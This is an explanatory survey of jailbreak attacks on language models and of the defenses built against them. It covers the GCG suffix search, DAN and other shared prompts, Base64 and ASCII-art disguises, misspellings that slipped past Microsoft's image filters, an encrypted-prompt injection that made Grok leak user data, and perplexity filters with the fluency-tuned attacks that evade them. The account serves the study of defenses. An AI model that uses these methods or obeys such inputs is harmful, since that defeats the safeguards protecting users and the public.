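# Jailbreak defenses built against one kind of attack, and how quickly they failed

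## Jailbreaks, automated attacks and adaptive attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from text scraped from the internet, which contains a good deal of harmful material, so developers train them further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Users have looked for ways around this training since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers and researchers have responded with a long series of defenses. Many of these target a single attack family, a group of attacks that share a technique such as role-play stories or encoded text. Such an attack-specific defense relies on some feature of the family and works as long as attackers keep that feature.

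People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one in which the user claimed to be studying the harms of language models and asked ChatGPT to help write test cases of forbidden text. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces the success of such prompts to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. This instruction looks harmless, and training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions. The second weakness is mismatched generalization, in which abilities from the model's original training extend to inputs that safety training never covered.

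Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker.

Researchers express the strength of an attack as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output. The rate depends on what counts as success. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a test set called AdvBench from 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, which it must make a reasonable attempt to comply with. Judging whether an attempt is reasonable may take a human. Automatic scoring takes less work but makes mistakes. Carlini and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained a chosen word, so they scored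 a success when Vicuna, an open chatbot, swore at the user and then explained that it was kidding. The rate is also higher when an attacker may try several prompts per request instead of one.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the writing of jailbreaks with a search program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string meant to stop the model from refusing.

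The search works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and computes, at each point, a probability for every possible next token. GCG uses these probabilities to score a suffix by how likely it makes an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. It targets the opening because a complete harmful answer could take many forms, and a model that has begun this way will usually continue. The restatement matters because a suffix that replaced the request with one for a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

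Let x stand for the whole prompt, suffix included, and t₁ … t_H for the tokens of the desired opening. The quantity to minimize, known as the loss, is

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model assigns the affirmative opening a high probability. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Begin with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives an estimate, for each position in the suffix and each token in the vocabulary, of how far the loss would fall after a swap. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each position, or 5,120 possible swaps in all.
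3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, run the model on each resulting prompt and compute the true loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Stop after 500 steps.

Step 3 checks candidates exactly because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The attack uses the gradient estimate to narrow down the candidates, then uses the exact check to choose the best one. A full run against one model therefore takes about 256,000 evaluations.

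Most of GCG's components already existed. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, also used gradients to propose token swaps and then tested them, but at each step it considered swaps at only one preselected position, while GCG considers every position. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG made Vicuna reproduce 88% of the harmful strings and AutoPrompt 25%. On Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

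Zou and colleagues also searched for a universal suffix, one that works on requests that weren't used to find it. The program sums the losses over 25 requests, adding each request only after the current suffix works on the earlier ones. A single suffix found this way succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-Chat.

The resulting strings are mostly gibberish, because the loss doesn't reward grammar or sense. Some fragments are half readable. One roughly asks the model to repeat the first sentence and put "Sure" next to it, which is close to what the search was optimizing for. Jailbreak suffixes can be gibberish, unlike older attacks on text classifiers, which had to preserve the meaning of the text they altered. But gibberish has high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability, so defenders could filter prompts by perplexity.

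A suffix computed on one model also often works on another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests.

| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
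| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because it counts a request as broken if any of the four suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, Google's model, the attackers also drew eight answers per prompt and needed only one to comply. Even with a single suffix, though, the success rates are far higher than for the bare requests, except on Claude 2.

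It is less certain why the suffixes transfer. Zou and colleagues suspected that part of the reason was that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it in some sense a copy of ChatGPT. Attacks on image models had long transferred better between a model and its copies. One could test this explanation by training copies of Claude and checking whether suffixes from those copies work better on Claude. In a similar experiment that they report, suffixes from models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success, but this doesn't settle the question because the average covers a range of target models. Copying also can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes worked on PaLM-2 too. Models that learn from similar text may share weaknesses. Searching longer did not always help, because transfer improved during the first half of a run and then declined as the suffix overfitted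 to the models under attack.

### What the attacker knows, and when

GCG needs gradients, which only someone with the model's parameters can compute. That level of access is called white-box, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, internal states and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may be just the finished text or may include the probabilities behind it. An attacker with gray-box access knows some of the system. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), the typical gray-box attacker lacks the parameters of the chatbot and of any detector that guards it. Usage varies, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner,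 2018) prefers to list item by item what a defender keeps secret.

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model a defense should be able to withstand. Jain and colleagues regard white-box robustness as an aspiration and gray-box robustness as the practical goal. They argue that companies keep the parameters of models like ChatGPT secret, and that anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals by further training and doesn't need a jailbreak. Attacks that transfer between models weaken the first point. The suffixes that broke GPT-3.5 were developed with white-box access to other models, so keeping GPT-3.5's parameters secret did not limit attackers to black-box methods.

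When an attack was designed matters as much as what the attacker can access. A static attack existed before the defense, and nobody has changed it in response. Examples include a collection of jailbreak prompts from the web and a GCG suffix computed on an undefended model. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Athalye and colleagues require that the attacker start only after the defender has specified the defense completely. If the defender then revises it, the attacker gets another turn. Running a standard search program afresh against a defended model does not quite qualify as adaptive. Nasr and colleagues object that researchers often use GCG this way, without altering it to suit the defense.

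### The record from image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some of their attempts. They expected little from such filters, since detectors of this kind had "universally failed" in computer vision. Those failures involved adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. A white-box attacker can find them easily by computing how each pixel affects the classifier's output, shifting all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeating.

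After several attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had failed, researchers tried to detect and reject the images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. Six were significantly less effective than believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. The paper introducing one detector reported that it caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, by an attacker still unaware of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of harmless images (false positives). Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. In one test, the attackers trained their own copy of a defended model on separate data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

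One of the ten detectors relied on an accidental feature of the images. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique that breaks images down into patterns ordered by how much they vary, to pictures of handwritten digits. Adversarial images put unusual weight on the last of these patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the picture, where the pixels of genuine digits are nearly always zero and the usual attacks left faint traces. An attacker could escape detection by avoiding the last patterns. Color photographs of objects did not show the difference at all. Carlini and Wagner judged only one defense not completely broken. It switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. This forced attackers to alter the photographs about five times as much, though people still could not see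 the changes.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes adaptive attacks on several combinations of weak defenses, including an ensemble of detectors, and concludes that the combinations were not significantly more resilient than their individual parts.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still exist but the defense spoils the gradient attackers use to find them, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no usable gradient. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so a tiny change in brightness usually changes nothing and the gradient is useless to the attacker.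 Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when running the classifier but substituted a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Combined with adversarial training (training a classifier on attacks against itself), the encoding had seemed to preserve 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Overall, the attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two defenses both used forms of adversarial training, and the more modest claims made for them held up.

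By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some adaptive attack, whereas almost none had in 2017. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen recent defenses it examined, meaning that it pushed their accuracy substantially below the published figures. Some kept part of their strength; one classifier's accuracy, for example, fell from 55% to 37%. The thirteen were not a random sample, because the attackers chose them to illustrate different ideas, but all had passed peer review at major conferences, and at least one had looked likely to hold when the attackers first considered it. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier paper, where it had suited a different defense.

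### How one defense broke

"The Odds are Odd", a detector from 2019, is among the clearest cases in that study. A classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. The detector adds random noise to an image many times and measures how the scores change. Its designers assumed that noise hardly changes the scores of an ordinary image but shifts those of an adversarial image markedly toward another label. The detector rejects an image if the average shift exceeds a threshold. The designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on a standard set of small photographs.

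Tramèr and colleagues began by writing the detector's test quantity as a sum of two parts. For the winning label y and a rival label i, with z for the scores, x for the image and δ for the noise, it is

average of [z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)ᵧ] + [z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ]

The first part of the sum is large when noise often changes the image's label to the rival one. The second is large when the classifier is unusually confident about the image without noise. An attack must keep the sum small to pass, and the standard attacks fail to do so. Attacks that push as hard as possible toward a wrong label make the classifier abnormally confident, which raises the second part. Attacks that look for the smallest possible alteration stop at the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the label back, which raises the first part.

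The attackers therefore changed the goal of the search. They picked an ordinary image with a different label, recorded its full set of scores and altered the target image until its scores matched, which also gave it an ordinary level of confidence. The classifier mislabeled every altered image, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and required more computation. The attackers then averaged over the noise during the search, so that the scores also matched when noise was present. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected harmless images. The detector had relied on a trait of existing attacks that attackers could remove without making their attacks less effective.

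### The testing rule

The field concluded from these episodes that a defense deserves trust only after people who know exactly how it works have tried hard to break it and failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) bases this rule on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography under which the attacker knows the whole design. A defender may still keep a secret if, like a cryptographic key, it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. That allows fresh random noise to be kept secret, but not the defense algorithm. Surviving attacks that ignore the defense is "necessary but not sufficient". The attacker must stay within the limits for which the defender claimed protection, such as the size of the permitted change to an image.

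Tramèr and colleagues argue that a list of old attacks can never serve as the test of a defense, because for any given attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it and is otherwise worthless. They also doubt that a program can replace the human attacker, since no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses they tested. Chatbot researchers were slow to start testing each defense with attacks designed for it. According to Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve chatbot defenses in 2025, most evaluations in the field used fixed sets of prompts or generic search programs.

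### Would text be easier to defend?

In mid-2023, one could reasonably argue that the rule might matter less for text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one token for another. Just before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues studied whether aligned models withstand attack. They gave the best existing programs for finding adversarial text up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna produce toxic words, and the highest success rate was 8%. When they instead altered an image shown to chatbots that accept pictures, they succeeded every time.

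To find out whether the text models were robust or the search programs were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, a small older model. For each one, brute force had already found an input that produced the desired output. The better program solved 11% of them, and 31% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. Because it missed solutions known to exist, its low success rate on Vicuna was no evidence that the model was safe. The researchers conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too, which GCG did within weeks.

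That showed such attacks existed, but not how well they would work against a defense. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier. An attacker can adjust about three thousand values in even a small photograph, which is enough to fool a classifier and a detector together. GCG had only 20 tokens to work with, and needed hundreds of thousands of evaluations just to overcome a model's training. If there were a filter in front of the model, the same 20 tokens would have to get past that too. Jain and colleagues found the text optimizers of the time weak, and left open whether stronger ones would arrive or whether filters protect text better than they had protected images.

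## Word blocklists and bans on known prompts, 2022 to 2023

The simplest way to stop a jailbreak is to recognize its text. In 2022 and 2023, when people still wrote most jailbreaks by hand, developers could try this in two ways. They could refuse any input that contained a word or phrase on a blocklist. They could also ban a complete prompt that users had shared online, either by rejecting inputs that closely matched it or by training the model to refuse it.

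Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, summarized the belief behind such bans, that a company such as OpenAI can find jailbreak prompts and blacklist them. Writing a jailbreak by hand takes creativity, which limits the number of effective ones, and people often post them on public sites such as jailbreakchat.com. Zhu and colleagues considered this belief too optimistic and presented a program that writes readable jailbreaks automatically. The belief was doubtful even for handwritten jailbreaks, because a ban works only if the developer can find the prompts and if blocking the text also stops the trick it contains.

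### DAN and other published prompts

The best-known published jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now". It instructs ChatGPT to play a character by that name and repeats that the character does not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for refusing. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the earliest copy in their data on Reddit, dated January 8, 2023. About a month later, variants were circulating on other Reddit forums and on the chat platform Discord.

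Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, dated December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 groups, most of them small and short-lived.

A blocklist could easily hold 1,400 prompts, but the set kept changing. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models such as GPT-4. Jailbreaks also grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT.

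Some prompts were hard to find. To avoid detection, writers on Discord asked others not to repost their jailbreaks on public sites, and one group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The collection also can't include jailbreaks that people never shared.

Jailbreak prompts did not stop working as soon as they became public. *Jailbroken* tested 32 harmful requests with four prompts that ranked highest on jailbreakchat.com in April 2023. On GPT-4, three of the prompts each worked for between 50% and 75% of the requests, and the fourth never worked. Claude v1.3 refused nearly every time. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play in general, not just particular prompts.

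This broader training also made Claude refuse a harmless request when a role-play prompt surrounded it. Such false positives could affect many users, since Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks closely resemble the ordinary prompts people use to have ChatGPT play a character in games and stories. The training also did not protect Claude against other attack families. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken* got an answer from Claude.

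### How long the prompts stayed usable

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the eleven largest groups, by combining them with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's usage policy banned. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the subject. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

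A jailbreak prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so tests on dated versions of GPT-3.5 are a better guide to how long it worked. The average success rate barely changed between the versions of March 1 and June 13, 2023, then fell sharply in the version of November 6. Prompts from early 2023 were therefore still usable in June, and most stopped working within the next five months.

The November version seems to have reacted to the jailbreak prompts rather than the questions. Without a jailbreak, all three versions of GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of Shen and colleagues' questions. The figure is high because the questions include requests for legal advice and political campaign material, which the model often answered. In November, adding a jailbreak made an answer less likely. GPT-3.5 even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the prompts that no longer worked.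 Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

They then altered the prompts in three ways. They used software to translate them into Chinese and back into English, which changes some of the words. They asked ChatGPT to reword them, using two different instructions. And they inserted random typos.

| GPT-3.5 version and form of the prompts | Average success | Most effective prompt |
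|---|---|---|
| March, original | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June, original | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November, original | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| November, translated and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| November, reworded (first instruction) | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| November, reworded (second instruction) | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| November, typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| November, typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| November, typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

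None of the alterations brought the average back to its June level, so the safeguard kept some of its effect. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the most effective prompt regained most of its effectiveness. On average, it took fewer than ten tries to find an altered version that did better than the original, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts. The safeguard had also missed some jailbreaks altogether, and three prompts in a sample from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any changes.

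### Splitting, encoding and mismatched generalization

Attackers can disguise a request more thoroughly than by rewording it or adding typos, as long as the model can still work out what it means. One method is to split sensitive words into fragments, which a blocklist would miss. *Jailbroken* used GPT-4 to pick out the words in each request that a content filter would probably flag, and then split those words. This succeeded on 34% of the requests against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude v1.3.

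Another method is to encode the whole request, for example in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Any programmer can decode it, but the encoded text has no recognizable words. Base64 requests that also asked for an encoded answer succeeded 34% of the time with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude.

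Many other disguises failed. Replacing letters with similar-looking digits worked on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and never with Claude. When requests were written in a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, Claude usually misunderstood them or gave an unrelated answer. A disguise only works if it is unfamiliar enough to avoid a refusal and the model can still read it.

*Jailbroken* attributes this pattern to mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model learned in its original training and what its safety training covered. Large models probably saw enough Base64 in their original training to follow instructions written in it, but the much smaller set of safety examples is unlikely to include harmful requests in Base64. Translation into another language may exploit the same gap, though *Jailbroken* lists it only as a possible disguise and doesn't test it separately. Shen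 and colleagues did test translation, but their final prompts were in English, so the test mostly shows the effect of rewording.

If this explanation is right, a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never complied with encoded requests, but only because it couldn't read them. Its answers to the Base64 attack were unclear 91% of the time. GPT-4 could read encoded requests and often complied. The published role-play prompts, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Jailbroken* concludes that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64, such as a keyword blocklist, can't flag a harmful request written in it.

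Attackers can also combine techniques. With GPT-4, an instruction to begin with a phrase of agreement succeeded on 22% of requests, a ban on the usual words of refusal on 25%, and Base64 on 34%. Together they succeeded on 56%, and a version with further additions reached 94%. A developer who blocks techniques one at a time would face a rapidly growing number of combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes that safety training overfits to the patterns in its examples, so attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

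The evidence for mismatched generalization is indirect, since outside researchers couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it part of "a prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for such failures are not sufficiently understood. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, a keyword blocklist fails whenever the model understands and complies with a harmful request that contains none of the listed words.

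### ArtPrompt

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can convey a word to a model without writing it out. Their attack, ArtPrompt, replaces the word that would trigger a refusal with ASCII art, a picture of the word made of typed characters. Models read these pictures poorly. GPT-4, the best of the five model families tested, identified only about 25% of single characters and 3% of short sequences. According to Jiang and colleagues, the attack still works because a model can infer the missing word from the rest of the request.

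ArtPrompt's developers tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest of five harm ratings. On average over five models, ArtPrompt succeeded 52% of the time when it could use any of several fonts and 36% with the single best font. The plain requests succeeded 1% of the time and GCG 26%. ArtPrompt was not the strongest attack on every model; two others did better on Llama 2, for example.

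Jiang and colleagues then added three defenses to the models: a perplexity filter; paraphrasing, which rewords the prompt before the chatbot receives it; and retokenization, which breaks the text into unusual tokens.

| Defense | ArtPrompt, best single font | ArtPrompt, any font |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | 35% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 17% | 39% |
| Retokenization | 29% | 52% |

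Paraphrasing worked best on average, probably because it disturbs the arrangement of the characters, but results differed widely between models. With any font allowed, paraphrasing cut the success rate on Claude from 52% to 8% but slightly raised it on GPT-4. Retokenization also lowered the rate on Claude, but raised it from 32% to 56% on GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the spaces it inserts acted as a new font. They didn't test a keyword blocklist, but one would have had nothing to match, because the attack removes the words that a sensible list would contain.

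Researchers tried to defend against jailbreaks written in ASCII art by training GPT-3.5 to read it. The trained model recognized 72% of the characters, up from 10%, and the share of its answers with the highest harm rating fell from 72% to 64%. The drop was four requests out of 50, too few to show that the training reduced harmful answers.

### Microsoft's image generators

In late 2023 and early 2024, the filters in Microsoft's commercial image tools, including Designer, Copilot Designer and Bing Image Creator, behaved much like a blocklist. Microsoft has not published how the filters worked, so they may have done more than match words.

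In December 2023 the artist Josh McDuffie showed that he could generate images of the mutilated heads of well-known politicians by replacing the word "blood" with a name for the fake blood used in films. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's own safeguards for its image model DALL-E 3 blocked the same prompt, which suggests that a better filter could have recognized the request.

A month later, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to online groups that were using Designer to make such images of celebrities. VentureBeat relayed that users could get past the filter by slightly misspelling a celebrity's name and by describing a suggestive scene without sexual terms. Microsoft then changed the tool, and these techniques stopped working.

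In March 2024 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, warned the US Federal Trade Commission that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexual images. Some came from harmless prompts, such as "pro choice", which reportedly led to pictures of demons and monsters. Microsoft responded by blocking phrases including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The technology site Stuff (2024) tried these phrases and confirmed that the tool refused them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* lists the misspelling "pro choce" among the blocked terms, so Microsoft had covered at least one variant.

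These blocks stopped particular prompts, but the image model could still produce the same kinds of pictures in response to other words. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that the tool could still generate images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. When Windows Central asked for a picture of a car accident, Copilot refused one request and accepted a more politely worded one.

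The blocks also affected harmless requests. Anyone who wanted an illustration for an article on the abortion debate could no longer use either side's usual name in the prompt. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* found that Bing Image Creator rejected every prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", for no obvious reason. The filter didn't prevent images of Caesar, since the prompt "Caesar" still produced pictures of a Roman leader.

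When Copilot blocks a harmless prompt, Microsoft suggests several workarounds to its employees. One is to replace the name Spider-Man with a description of a superhero in a red suit, which will produce a similar picture. McDuffie used the same technique, and a determined attacker can get around the filter in the same way.

### Encrypted prompts in 2026

Disguised requests could still get past commercial safeguards in 2026. In August, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* described an attack that the security company Adversa AI had discovered. Both xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini can run programs. Their safeguards checked the text of a prompt without running anything, so they detected nothing harmful in an encrypted request. The chatbot then ran a program to decrypt the request and treated the result as more trustworthy than text from a user.

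Adversa used this technique as a jailbreak against Gemini, to get material its filters normally block. It used a prompt injection against Grok, in which instructions on a web page made the chatbot send a user's private data to the attacker. The safeguards were more advanced than a list of words, but they had the same weakness that *Jailbroken* had described three years earlier. In 2023 an attacker had to choose a code the model had learned to read, but a chatbot that can run programs can read almost any code if the attacker supplies the means to decrypt it.

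Adversa reported the attack to xAI on June 3. When it published its findings, it had received no response and the attack still worked on Grok. The attack had become less successful on Gemini by August, but Adversa did not know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both.

Most attackers may not need elaborate methods. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an article by the consultancy Convective, relays an August 2026 analysis by Cisco Talos, a security research group. Talos examined records of prompts to chatbots and coding agents, recovered from real attackers' computers, and found no sophisticated encoding. Usually the attackers just wrote that they had permission, and the model complied. A blocklist would do little against this, because people who do have permission use the same words.

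## Perplexity filters against gibberish suffixes, from August 2023

Blocklists do little against GCG, because its search can generate a new suffix for every request. But nearly all of the suffixes are gibberish, which has high perplexity. In August 2023, about a month after GCG appeared, researchers began testing filters that reject prompts whose perplexity is too high. Such a filter can stop a suffix that nobody has seen before, but only if the suffix is gibberish.

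### How a perplexity filter works

The negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a token expresses how surprising the token is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 carries about 3 nats of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 3,000 carries about 8. The perplexity of a text x with t tokens is the exponential of the average surprise:

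PPL(x) = exp[−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The score depends on which model is used to compute it, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects the prompt if that perplexity exceeds a threshold. Because perplexity depends on the average loss per token, ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt can hide a gibberish suffix. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens at 3 nats each and the suffix has 20 tokens at 8 nats each, for an average of 5.5 nats. If the attacker adds 400 tokens of ordinary prose at 2 nats each, the average falls to about 2.3 nats.

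| Text measured | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3 nats | about 20 |
| Request and suffix | 5.5 nats | about 245 |
| Request, suffix and 400 ordinary tokens | 2.3 nats | about 10 |
| Any 10 tokens inside the suffix | 8 nats | about 2,980 |

The added prose makes the attack look more natural than the bare request. A windowed filter prevents this by dividing the prompt into short stretches and rejecting the whole prompt if any stretch exceeds the perplexity threshold. A 10-token window inside the suffix still has a perplexity of about 2,980, however much text surrounds the suffix.

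Windows also make the filter more sensitive to unusual but harmless text. A rare name or a line of code barely changes the average perplexity of a long prompt, but it can dominate the average of a ten-token window. The defender has to set a higher threshold for windows or accept more false positives.

### GPT-2 as a gibberish detector

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) tested the whole-prompt approach. They ran GCG against Vicuna on 67 harmful requests, collected 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000, and every prompt with a real suffix scored above 200. The prompts that scored lower still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts with, which doesn't work as an attack.

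Harmless prompts can have high perplexity too. Alon and Kamfonas gathered about 175,000 harmless prompts from conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, programming tasks and other sources. Some had ten times the perplexity of the GCG prompts. High perplexity was especially common among single words and short phrases that contained code, formulas, misspellings or languages other than English. A threshold that catches the attacks will therefore also reject some ordinary users' prompts.

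Length helped to separate the two groups. A GCG prompt is fairly long, since it consists of a complete request and a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexity were very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on just two numbers for each prompt, its perplexity and its length in tokens. They evaluated it by its F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false positive. If the filter catches c attacks, misses m and wrongly flags f harmless prompts, the score is

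F2 = 5c / (5c + 4m + f)

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. Judging by the F2 scores, it wrongly flagged only about one of some 26,000 harmless prompts. Real users might trigger the filter more often, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that data closer to real conversations would be better.

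The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test. These prompts, designed for GPT-4, had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text, so neither of the two numbers distinguished them. The 99.1% score measures only how well the classifier recognizes one attack family.

Alon and Kamfonas also recognized that attackers might respond by lowering the perplexity of their suffixes. Researchers attacking other kinds of language software had already tried to minimize perplexity so that their adversarial text would read fluently. Alon and Kamfonas wrote that their proposal would not be relevant to such an attack if it reached the perplexity of human writing.

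### Asking GCG for fluent suffixes

In September 2023 Jain and colleagues tested the whole-prompt filter and the windowed filter, then tried to evade them. They measured perplexity with the chatbot under attack instead of GPT-2. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that all of these requests would pass, and set the threshold for 10-token windows the same way.

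GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to an unprotected Vicuna. Both filters caught every GCG prompt for that model. Across four other open models, the windowed filter also caught every prompt, and the other filter missed only about 1% of those for ChatGLM.

Both filters also flagged many harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots. Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. With Vicuna, the rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten harmless prompts. They suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defense instead of rejecting them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

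For the adaptive attack, they gave GCG a second objective:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

Here L_target is GCG's original loss, L_ppl is low when the suffix is fluent, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.1, the suffixes nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Requests with these suffixes also worked little better than requests without any, and at higher values of α the attack became ineffective.

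Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. One can't simply multiply these rates, because the suffixes that pass may not be the ones that work. Still, they suggest that a determined attacker using GCG would sometimes get through.

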